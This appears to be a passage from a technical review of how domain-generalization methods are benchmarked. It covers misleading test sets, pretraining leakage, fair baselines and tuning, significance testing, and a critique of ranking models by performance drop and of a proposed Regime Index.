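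The two-cue example shows how misleading a test set can be. Suppose the unstable cue keeps 80% of its strength in the test data. A rule that uses both cues is then 89.8% accurate, while the robust rule, which uses only the stable cue, is 84.1% accurate. If the unstable cue later reverses, the robust rule is more accurate by 34 points, but the test results would not reveal this advantage.

A well-specified test has to make the cue harmful. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) state that the non-causal correlation must reverse in the test data, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough. In the two-cue example, the cue became harmful when its strength fell to about 41% of the original.

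The audit by Salaudeen and colleagues found that most leading datasets still show accuracy on the line and that only a few are well specified. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) says that the audited datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS. It also describes a model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays that had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The model would score well on a test set full of patients who already have tubes, but the patients who need it haven't been diagnosed yet and have no tubes.

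This weakens the case for ERM in domain generalization but doesn't overturn it. ERM's good results in DomainBed show that the special methods add little under shifts like those in most of its datasets, and a developer who expects such shifts can rely on that. Those results provide little evidence about shifts that reverse a cue. Colored MNIST is the one dataset in DomainBed with such a shift, and IRM clearly beat ERM on it under oracle selection.

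A well-specified dataset has no accuracy on the line, but a poorly specified one can lack it too. Miller and colleagues found only a loose relation ($R^2=0.44$) when they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. No misleading cue had reversed in either case. Checking for a line is therefore a good way to rule datasets out, but it doesn't show that the remaining datasets contain a harmful cue, which requires separate evidence.

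### Harmful cases hidden in an average

A dataset can also show a rising line overall and still contain many examples on which better models do worse. In the two-cue example, suppose the unstable cue works as usual for 85% of the test examples and is reversed for the other 15%. The rule that uses both cues scores 85.8% overall, compared with 84.1% for the rule that uses only the stable cue, but it scores only 50% on the reversed examples. The stable-cue rule scores higher overall only when the reversed share passes about 19%.

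*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a search method called OODSelect to find subsets of widely used benchmarks in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Some of these subsets contain more than half of the test set. Such a search could also collect mislabelled images, since better models disagree with wrong labels more often. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the subsets are semantically coherent, which makes that explanation less likely.

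Averages over domains can hide the same kind of failure. The method proposed in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) only matched its competitors in average accuracy but did better in the worst domain.

### When the line slopes down

If a cue is harmful enough, the models that do best on familiar data should do worst on new data. Researchers had rarely reported this pattern in real datasets. Teney, Lin and colleagues argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies missed it because of the models they chose to compare.

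Teney and colleagues used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. Miller and colleagues had found no clear trend there between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on a new hospital: models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new one. Teney and colleagues started with ten networks that differed only in their random seed for pretraining. They froze each network and retrained its last layer for between one and ten passes through the data, with ten new seeds, giving 1,000 models. For nearly every network, further training slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models trained for ten passes, much as earlier studies had done. Adding models trained to rely on different features from one another made the downward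 slope much clearer.

They then tried five more datasets and found inverse patterns in four, including Waterbirds and a collection of paper abstracts split by date. They don't claim to know how common such cases are, but they informally expect the pattern to depend on the size of the shift. Under a mild shift, in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the new data would rise together. Under a larger one, models with equal in-distribution accuracy would differ widely on the new data. Under a severe shift, one accuracy would fall as the other rose, and under an extreme shift, every model would fail.

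When accuracy on the test domain falls as accuracy on the training domains rises, choosing models by validation accuracy on the training domains discards the most robust ones. A study that does this can't find the trade-off, because it keeps only the models that do best on the training domains.

Wrong labels can also make the slope negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a cue for the label. With clean labels, accuracy on familiar and new data rose together. When many labels were randomly wrong, among networks that fitted the training data perfectly, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on new data. The relation was still positive, but weaker, for networks that did not fit the training data perfectly.

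To fit a wrong label, a model has to use irrelevant details of that example. Sanyal and colleagues prove how this can add up in a linear classifier. Let $m$ be the number of irrelevant features it uses, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. Suppose the shift moves these features against their weights by $\gamma$ on average, with a random spread of $\sigma$ in each. If $C$ is the highest score of any example in the positive class, and $C\le\tau\gamma m$, the shift flips each positive prediction with probability at least

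$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma-C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

For example, when $\tau=M=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\sigma=1$ and $C=2$, the shift flips at least 22% of these predictions with 50 irrelevant features and at least 99% with 100. More data can make this worse, because the same rate of labelling errors produces more wrong labels to fit. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

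### Has the model already seen the test domain?

If a model has already learned from drawings, testing it on drawings doesn't show how well it generalizes from photographs. Nearly all the image methods in DomainBed start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and some of the test domains look a lot like ImageNet.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for signs of this leakage by comparing linear probing, which trains only the last layer, with fine-tuning. Linear probing depends more on pretraining, and fine-tuning depends more on the training domains. They argue that if linear probing scores higher, most of the accuracy in the test domain probably comes from pretraining. They also used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower for more similar image collections, to measure how different each domain is from ImageNet.

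| Test domain | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, photographs | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art paintings | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Linear probing won in the three domains closest to ImageNet and lost badly in the three furthest from it. Kumar and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning damages good features would also fit the first three rows. But under either explanation, a method could score well there just by preserving what the network learned in pretraining, even if it learned nothing useful from the training domains.

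As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose comparing methods using either no pretraining or self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without their labels. On Office-Home, a ResNet-50 with one kind of self-supervised pretraining averaged 43.4% with linear probing and 57.3% with fine-tuning, so the advantage of linear probing disappeared. Self-supervised features may simply suit a linear classifier less well, so this doesn't prove that the leakage disappeared too. But the rankings changed when they reran ten algorithms under their new rules, so some of the old rankings depended on the starting weights.

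Test labels can also leak through the choice of hyperparameters. Even a researcher who follows DomainBed's selection rules might narrow the search range after seeing test results. Yu and colleagues propose testing every trained model on several new domains at once, since settings that suit one domain may not suit the others. They tried this on DomainNet and *NICO++* (2023), a dataset of photographs taken in different contexts, such as on grass or in dim light. In one group of three *NICO++* domains, choosing settings separately for each domain with its test labels raised average accuracy by 1.26 points over choosing with training-domain data. Using the same settings for all three cut this gain to 0.72 points. In another group, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points.

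Leakage is harder to rule out for models trained on images and captions from the web, such as CLIP. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets from the ImageNet era were meant to contain styles absent from training, whereas web-scale training data cover so many styles that they may include the test domains. A direct check would be to retrain the model without any drawings or paintings and see how much accuracy on drawings remains, but few developers could afford another pretraining run for a large model.

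The high scores of CLIP and DINOv2 on DomainBed's datasets are still useful to someone who wants to classify sketches, wherever the models' ability came from. The scores are weaker evidence of how the models would perform on data that rarely appear on the web, such as readings from a factory's own sensors.

### Shifts of several named kinds

One dataset can't represent every shift, and a collection can easily favour one kind. *OoD-Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, in which new features appear, from correlation shift, in which existing features change their relation to the label. It reports that algorithms that do well on one kind have limitations on the other. An average score across both kinds would depend mainly on how many datasets of each it included.

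Of the nine benchmarks that *NICO++* compares, its own dataset has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift, which the paper treats as a strength. The dataset is suitable for testing unfamiliar backgrounds and lighting, but by Salaudeen and colleagues' standard, it is probably a poor test of whether a method ignores a cue that reverses. *NICO++* also notes that other common benchmarks have only four to six domains, and treats holding out one domain at a time as a compromise forced by this shortage.

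Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to find shifts that do change a cue. Data from before and after such an event can contain a large change that nobody designed with a particular method in mind.

### Graded difficulty

A test at one level of difficulty shows which method does better there, but not where the ranking changes. In the two-cue example, the ranking at 80% of the cue's original strength is the opposite of the ranking at full reversal, and only a series of levels would show that the change happens near 41%. *SIMSHIFT* and the uncertainty benchmark by Lawal and colleagues both include shifts at several levels of difficulty.

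*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines two kinds of shift in its Rotated-Colored MNIST by rotating the digits in steps of 45° and changing the relation between colour and label in steps of 0.1, up to a reversal. Researchers can change the colour relation while keeping the rotation fixed, so they can tell which of the two causes a failure. However, coloured digits are much simpler than medical scans or customer records.

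How the difficulty levels are set also matters. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) uses a benchmark of animal breeds and backgrounds whose easy, medium and hard levels reflect how well a standard ERM model does. The hard level is therefore sure to be hard for ERM, which puts ERM at a disadvantage against methods that weren't used to set the levels. Setting the levels with a measure that doesn't depend on any competing method, such as the angle of rotation or the share of images with a reversed cue, avoids this.

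### How much accuracy is attainable?

A low score on new data may mean that a method generalizes badly, or just that the new data are harder. Miller and colleagues found signs that the new data were harder when they used ImageNet networks to classify CIFAR-10 images and their copies. The networks had not been trained on CIFAR-10, so their training gave them no advantage on the original images, but they still did somewhat worse on the copies.

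A reference model trained on the target domain helps separate the two explanations. A benchmark's creators can set aside some labelled target data, train the same kind of network on it, and test that network on the rest. If ERM scores 58% and the reference model scores 60%, a robust method has little room to improve on ERM, whereas a reference score of 95% would leave plenty.

Such a reference can set too high a target, however, because it learns cues that nobody could have known about in advance. In DomainBed's Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images in the three domains. A model trained on the target domain can learn that domain's colour rule and reach accuracies of 90%, 80% and 90%, an average of 86.7%. A fairer target for a method that has to work without knowing the new colour rule is 75%, the most that a model using only the digit's shape can reach given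 the label noise.

On Colored MNIST, *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) reports 76.0% accuracy for its own method with models chosen by training-domain validation, where all nine of DomainBed's algorithms scored about 52%. If its version of the dataset has the usual label noise, the method has essentially solved this test, leaving later methods little room to show an improvement.

When researchers know the misleading cue, they can estimate the fairer target directly by removing that cue. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) does this with grey versions of coloured digits. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy.

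| Training images | Colour removed | IRM | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0 | 72.0 | 69.0 |
| 2,000 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 90.0 |

With 500 training images, ERM gets 31% of the test images wrong, but a model given no colour information still gets 18% wrong. So the misleading cue accounts for about 13 points of ERM's error, and the rest comes from having few examples or from digits that are hard to read. With 2,000 training images, the cue adds only three points to ERM's error, so even a method that ignored colour perfectly could improve on ERM by at most three points.

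## How should the comparison be run and scored?

A comparison can be unfair even with a good test set. A new method can appear to win because its inventors tuned it more than the baseline, or because it was one of twenty methods tested and scored highest by chance. A simple method can appear to win if researchers score it on how little its accuracy changed, even when its rival was more accurate on the new data. Researchers can avoid most of these errors with little effort by setting the rules before they see any test results.

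### Baselines in steps

A single baseline can't show where a method's accuracy comes from. A series of them can:

1. A predictor that ignores the input, such as the commonest class or the mean. On the Waterbirds training images, answering "landbird" every time is right in 76.8% of cases.
2. A linear model, either on the raw inputs or, for images and text, on the features of a frozen pretrained network.
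3. Ordinary training (ERM), with the same pretrained weights as the new method and equally careful tuning.
4. The new method without its new part.

The first baseline shows whether a measure rewards predictions that contain no information, which was the main issue in the dispute over gene-perturbation models. The fourth shows what the new part of a method contributes, but reporting only that comparison can make the method look better than it is. For example, SCER adds two penalties to group DRO. In Park and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, it beat group DRO by 12.6 points but last-layer retraining by only 0.2, so a developer working on this dataset would have little reason to use the penalties.

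For some problems, labelling data from the new domain is a simple alternative to the usual baselines. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. If labels from the new domain are affordable, a comparison should show how much accuracy a few hundred of them would add.

### Equal preparation

Careless tuning of the baseline can create all of a method's lead. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (*Improving Baselines in the Wild*, 2021) retrained the ordinary baseline for FMoW, the satellite image dataset in WILDS, changing only routine settings. They compared it with the published results of Fish, a method designed for domain shift. The table shows accuracy on images from later years than the training data.

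| Method | Worst region, validation | Worst region, test | All regions, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, original settings | 50.2 | 31.4 | 51.9 |
| ERM, batches of 20 images instead of 64 | 52.4 | 34.4 | 52.5 |
| ERM, also with a higher learning rate and more frequent checkpoints | 52.5 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| Fish | 49.5 | 34.6 | 51.8 |

Fish's lead of about three points in the worst region disappeared, and ERM ended up nearly four points ahead over all regions. The original comparison therefore partly reflected differences in settings. Fish might gain from the same changes, so this result doesn't show that it is useless.

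The number of settings tried also affects the comparison. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of randomly chosen settings varies normally with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a search can identify the best setting, the best of 20 will be about 3.7 points above the average setting, and the best of 100 about 5.0 points above it. A researcher who gives the new method 100 trials and the baseline 20 will therefore find a lead of about 1.3 points that comes entirely from the extra trials.

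An equal budget can mean equal trials or equal computing time. Some methods take several times as long per pass through the data as others, so the two definitions can lead to quite different searches. Either is defensible if researchers state which they used. A plot of accuracy against budget is better, because it shows whether the ranking depends on the choice.

Large pretrained models are harder to prepare equally for a test. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2026) writes that benchmarks now influence what goes into training, which complicates comparisons. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he compares this to a weaker student cramming for an exam. His remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing. Under distribution shift, this solves only part of the problem. Fine-tuning two models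 on the same photographs gives them equal practice at the task, but if only one saw sketches in pretraining, it will still have an advantage on them.

Researchers should also declare in advance how they will choose among trained models, whether by training-domain validation, leave-one-domain-out or an oracle. How often they evaluate the model and which metric they use can matter as much as the rule. On the wildlife-camera data, Irie and colleagues raised validation accuracy from 64.7% to 66.6% by evaluating the model every 1,000 steps instead of once per pass through the data. When they chose the checkpoint by F1 score instead of accuracy, validation accuracy was 2.5 points lower, at 64.1%. On the test set the difference shrank to 0.4 points, with accuracies of 69.0% and 68.6%. The test images came from different cameras, so the improvement on the validation set didn't carry over.

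### How much of a lead is luck?

Much of the literature calls a method better because it has more bold numbers in a results table, according to *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024). Bold marks the highest score, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose $k$ methods all have true accuracy $a$, and researchers measure each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $s$, the standard error. The best measured accuracy $\hat a_i$ is then on average

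$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat a_i\big]=a+s\,m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses a standard error of 0.5 points.

| Equally good methods | $m_k$ | How much better the best one looks than it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 points |

If ERM is one of the 20, the winner will also lead ERM by 0.9 points on average, even though all 20 are equally good. Many published leads in domain generalization are about this size. A standard error of 0.5 points isn't unusually large either, since a model with 80% accuracy has that much error just from the random choice of 6,400 test examples.

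The simplest fix is to measure the winner again, using new training runs and test data that weren't used to pick it. Competitions often do this by ranking entries on one set of hidden labels while the contest is open and on another at the end. In a chapter on judging competitions, Pavão lists this two-phase ranking among the ways to reduce randomness in the result.

Fresh test data matter because a test set becomes less reliable with reuse. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that when researchers adjust their models after seeing test scores, the models come to depend on the test data, which invalidates the usual confidence bounds. In an extreme case, a researcher could submit 100 lists of random guesses to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, reverse every list that scores below 50%, and then take the majority answer to each question. Those answers would be right on about 60% of the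 test questions but only 50% of any others. One defence is to add random noise to each score before the researcher sees it, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention for test domains.

### What to repeat and what to compare

Many papers train the chosen model several times with different random seeds and report the spread. This spread leaves out variation from the hyperparameter search, since every run uses the same hyperparameters. DomainBed included that variation by repeating the whole study three times, search included. But repeating the study doesn't measure how much the result depends on the choice of datasets.

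For that, researchers can compare two methods dataset by dataset. If the scores of methods $A$ and $B$ have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is

$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

so a high correlation makes the difference much more precise than either score. In DomainBed, ERM's accuracy under training-domain selection ranged from 41.2% on DomainNet to 98.0% on the rotated digits. If we treat the seven scores for ERM and the seven for CORAL as unrelated, CORAL's average lead of 0.2 points has a standard error of about 11 points. But both methods find the same datasets hard. Subtracting ERM's score from CORAL's on each dataset first brings the standard error down to 0.23 points. The lead is still smaller than its standard error.

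Testing many methods also produces false discoveries. If 20 useless changes to ERM each have a 5% chance of passing a significance test, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This raises the lead a method needs to pass from about 2 standard errors with one comparison to about 3 with 20.

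DomainBed makes 56 comparisons with ERM under each selection rule (eight methods on seven datasets), which raises the threshold for a significant difference to about 3.3 standard errors. Mixup's lead over ERM on Office-Home, 69.0 to 67.5, is 2.9 standard errors, which is below the threshold. ERM's lead over Mixup on DomainNet, 41.2 to 39.6, is about 7 standard errors, well above it. The standard errors are rough because they come from only three repetitions, so a careful test would require larger leads.

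Averaging ranks across datasets brings a different problem, because adding weak methods can change which method leads. Suppose method A beats method B on two datasets and loses on a third, so A has the better average rank, 1.33 to 1.67. Now add two weak methods that lose to both on the first two datasets but come between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2.0 and B's stays at 1.67, so B leads even though neither method's scores changed. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt warns that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top models in this way. Averaging each method's score difference from a fixed baseline avoids this problem.

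### Level and drop

The hospital comparison in *Epistemic Compression*, a preprint by Steffen Lukas, shows what happens when models are ranked only by their drop in performance. Lukas used 68,546 intensive-care stays to compare two models that predict death in hospital. He trained both on stays from the first period, 2008 to 2014. The second period, 2015 to 2016, covers a change in the diagnosis coding system, and the third runs from 2017 to 2019. The table shows each model's AUROC. Its last row is an added illustration, a rule that gives every patient the same risk.

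| Model | 2008–2014 (training data) | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 | Drop, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, nine chosen inputs | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 | −0.006 |
| Neural network, all numeric inputs | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 | 0.194 |
| The same risk for everyone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

The network ranked patients better in both later periods, by 0.024 and 0.021, and lost only because Lukas scored the methods on stability. By that rule, assigning every patient the same risk would also beat the network, because its ranking would stay at chance level in every period.

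The drop of 0.194 doesn't measure the effect of the shift either, because the network's 0.954 is its score on the same patients it was trained on, and a flexible network can partly memorize them. To separate memorization from shift, Lukas would have to hold out some of the 2008 to 2014 stays from training. If the network scored 0.78 on those, the shift would account for only 0.02 of the drop. Logistic regression with nine inputs can memorize very little, so its training score is probably close to its score on held-out patients.

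The two models also had different inputs, so logistic regression may have stayed steady because it is simple or because someone left out the inputs that later changed. Training a network on the nine inputs and a logistic regression on the full set would help separate these explanations.

It is reasonable to care about stability, because a hospital that expects an AUROC of 0.95 and gets 0.76 may rely on the model too much. But a held-out score takes almost no computation and would have corrected most of that overestimate before anyone used the model.

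Lukas recommends a better rule, the Compression Superiority Test. Practitioners train both models on the same data, compare them on shifted data, and adopt the complex one only if it is significantly better by some margin. He doesn't set the margin, though elsewhere in the preprint he treats 0.05 AUROC as clinically significant. With that margin, the hospital would keep logistic regression, because the complex model's gain of about 0.02 isn't worth the extra complexity. That is a sensible reason to choose logistic regression, but it doesn't make it the more robust model.

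On Lukas's loan data, logistic regression was more stable than a transformer and more accurate after the shift. The transformer, trained on loans from 2011 and 2012, scored 0.720 on those loans and 0.039 less, or 0.681, on loans from 2015 and 2016. Logistic regression with eight inputs never scored below 0.674 and gained 0.020 between the first period and the last, so it must have reached at least 0.694. Boosted trees may have done about as well as logistic regression. Lukas writes that their training score was similar to the transformer's and that they lost 0.020, which would put them near 0.70.

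A results table should give each method's scores on held-out familiar data, on the new data, and in the worst domain. Readers can calculate the drop from these scores, or effective robustness if there are enough models to fit a line. The worst-domain score needs its own error bar because it is the minimum of several noisy scores. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of five domains, and each domain has 200 test examples, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 77% on average.

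### The Regime Index

Lukas also proposes a way to predict when simple models will win. His Regime Index scores a problem from 0 to 5 by adding up five indicators, each worth up to one point:

- Relations in the data weaken over two to five years, so that AUROC falls by more than 0.05.
- Models fail to transfer between institutions without retraining.
- There are fewer than 100 examples for each variable that really matters.
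- The labels are subjective or stand in for something else, as when readmission stands in for poor care.
- Nobody knows the causal structure well enough to build it into a model.

Developers should use a simple model if the score is 3 or more, and a complex one is viable if it is 1 or less. In between, they should run the Compression Superiority Test. He applied the index to 15 problems, drawn from published work and his own analyses, and reports that it matched the better strategy in 13. The table shows the ten problems that scored 3 or more. Model performance is given as AUROC, except for stocks, where it is given as Sharpe ratios, and most of the results come from shifted data.

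| Problem | Simple method | Complex method | Winner in the preprint | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.716 | 0.740 | Simple | Complex |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.68 | 0.65 | Simple | Simple |
| Sepsis | 0.74 | 0.63 | Simple | Simple |
| Loan default | 0.674 | 0.671 | Simple | Simple |
| Reoffending | 0.65 | 0.65 | Simple | Tie |
| Income | 0.80 | 0.88 | Complex | Complex |
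| Stock portfolios | 0.89 | 0.54 | Simple | Simple |
| Cancer gene expression | 0.69 | 0.62 | Simple | Simple |
| Economic forecasting | 0.82 | 0.78 | Simple | Simple |
| Psychiatric deterioration | 0.71 | 0.73 | Complex | Complex |

If the higher score wins, simple methods win six of the ten, lose three and tie one. The index's overall agreement then falls from 13 of 15 to 11 of 15, or 73%. Lukas's method gives a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 89% for that figure, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

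The other five problems are protein structure, weather, ImageNet, board games and translation. The complex method won on all five, as the index predicts, but Lukas did not require a strict test under shift for them, so they can't show that the index predicts what happens under shift. The "simple" methods for these problems also include numerical weather prediction, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, and the chess engine Stockfish.

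The scoring rules also favour simple methods because a complex method had to show a statistically significant gain on new data, while a simple one needed only a smaller drop. The index is partly circular too, because its first two indicators give a problem points when models lose accuracy in new conditions, and the winner then depends on which model loses less.

Lukas describes the synthesis as exploratory, and the result of six wins to three still leans towards simple methods on problems of this kind. But ten problems that one author selected can't support the index's strongest advice, that simplicity is mandatory at 3 points or more.

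### Matching the claim to the test

A benchmark score measures performance on one dataset and one learning problem, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that any wider claim needs further assumptions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no method clearly beat ERM in DomainBed, but carefully add that they don't claim these methods could never improve on it. Concluding that domain generalization methods don't work would overreach, since a different kind of shift or a better selection rule could change the result.

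In the intensive-care data, a logistic regression with nine inputs kept a steadier AUROC than a network with many more inputs, but ranked patients slightly less well. This result is likewise too narrow to support the claim that simple models are more robust in medicine.

A method's rank may carry over to new data better than its accuracy does. Hardt considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. The best evidence comes from *ImageNot* (2024), which built a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible while keeping it the same size. The main network designs of the ImageNet era ranked in the same order on both datasets, with similar relative improvements. However, *ImageNot* trained every network from scratch on the new data, so its result suggests only that a design that learns one problem well tends to learn another well. The order may not hold when a trained model meets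 data unlike its training data. It frequently didn't in WhyShift, where the relation between inputs and labels often changed.

Claims that a simple method is "just as good" need as much evidence as claims that a new one is better. Researchers should say how large a difference they can rule out, not just that they found no significant difference, because a small or noisy study will rarely find one even if it exists. On the seven DomainBed datasets, the 95% confidence interval for CORAL's average lead over ERM runs from about −0.4 to +0.8 points. For datasets like these, that is decent evidence that CORAL's average advantage is less than a point. An interval from −5 to +5 would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing between the two methods.
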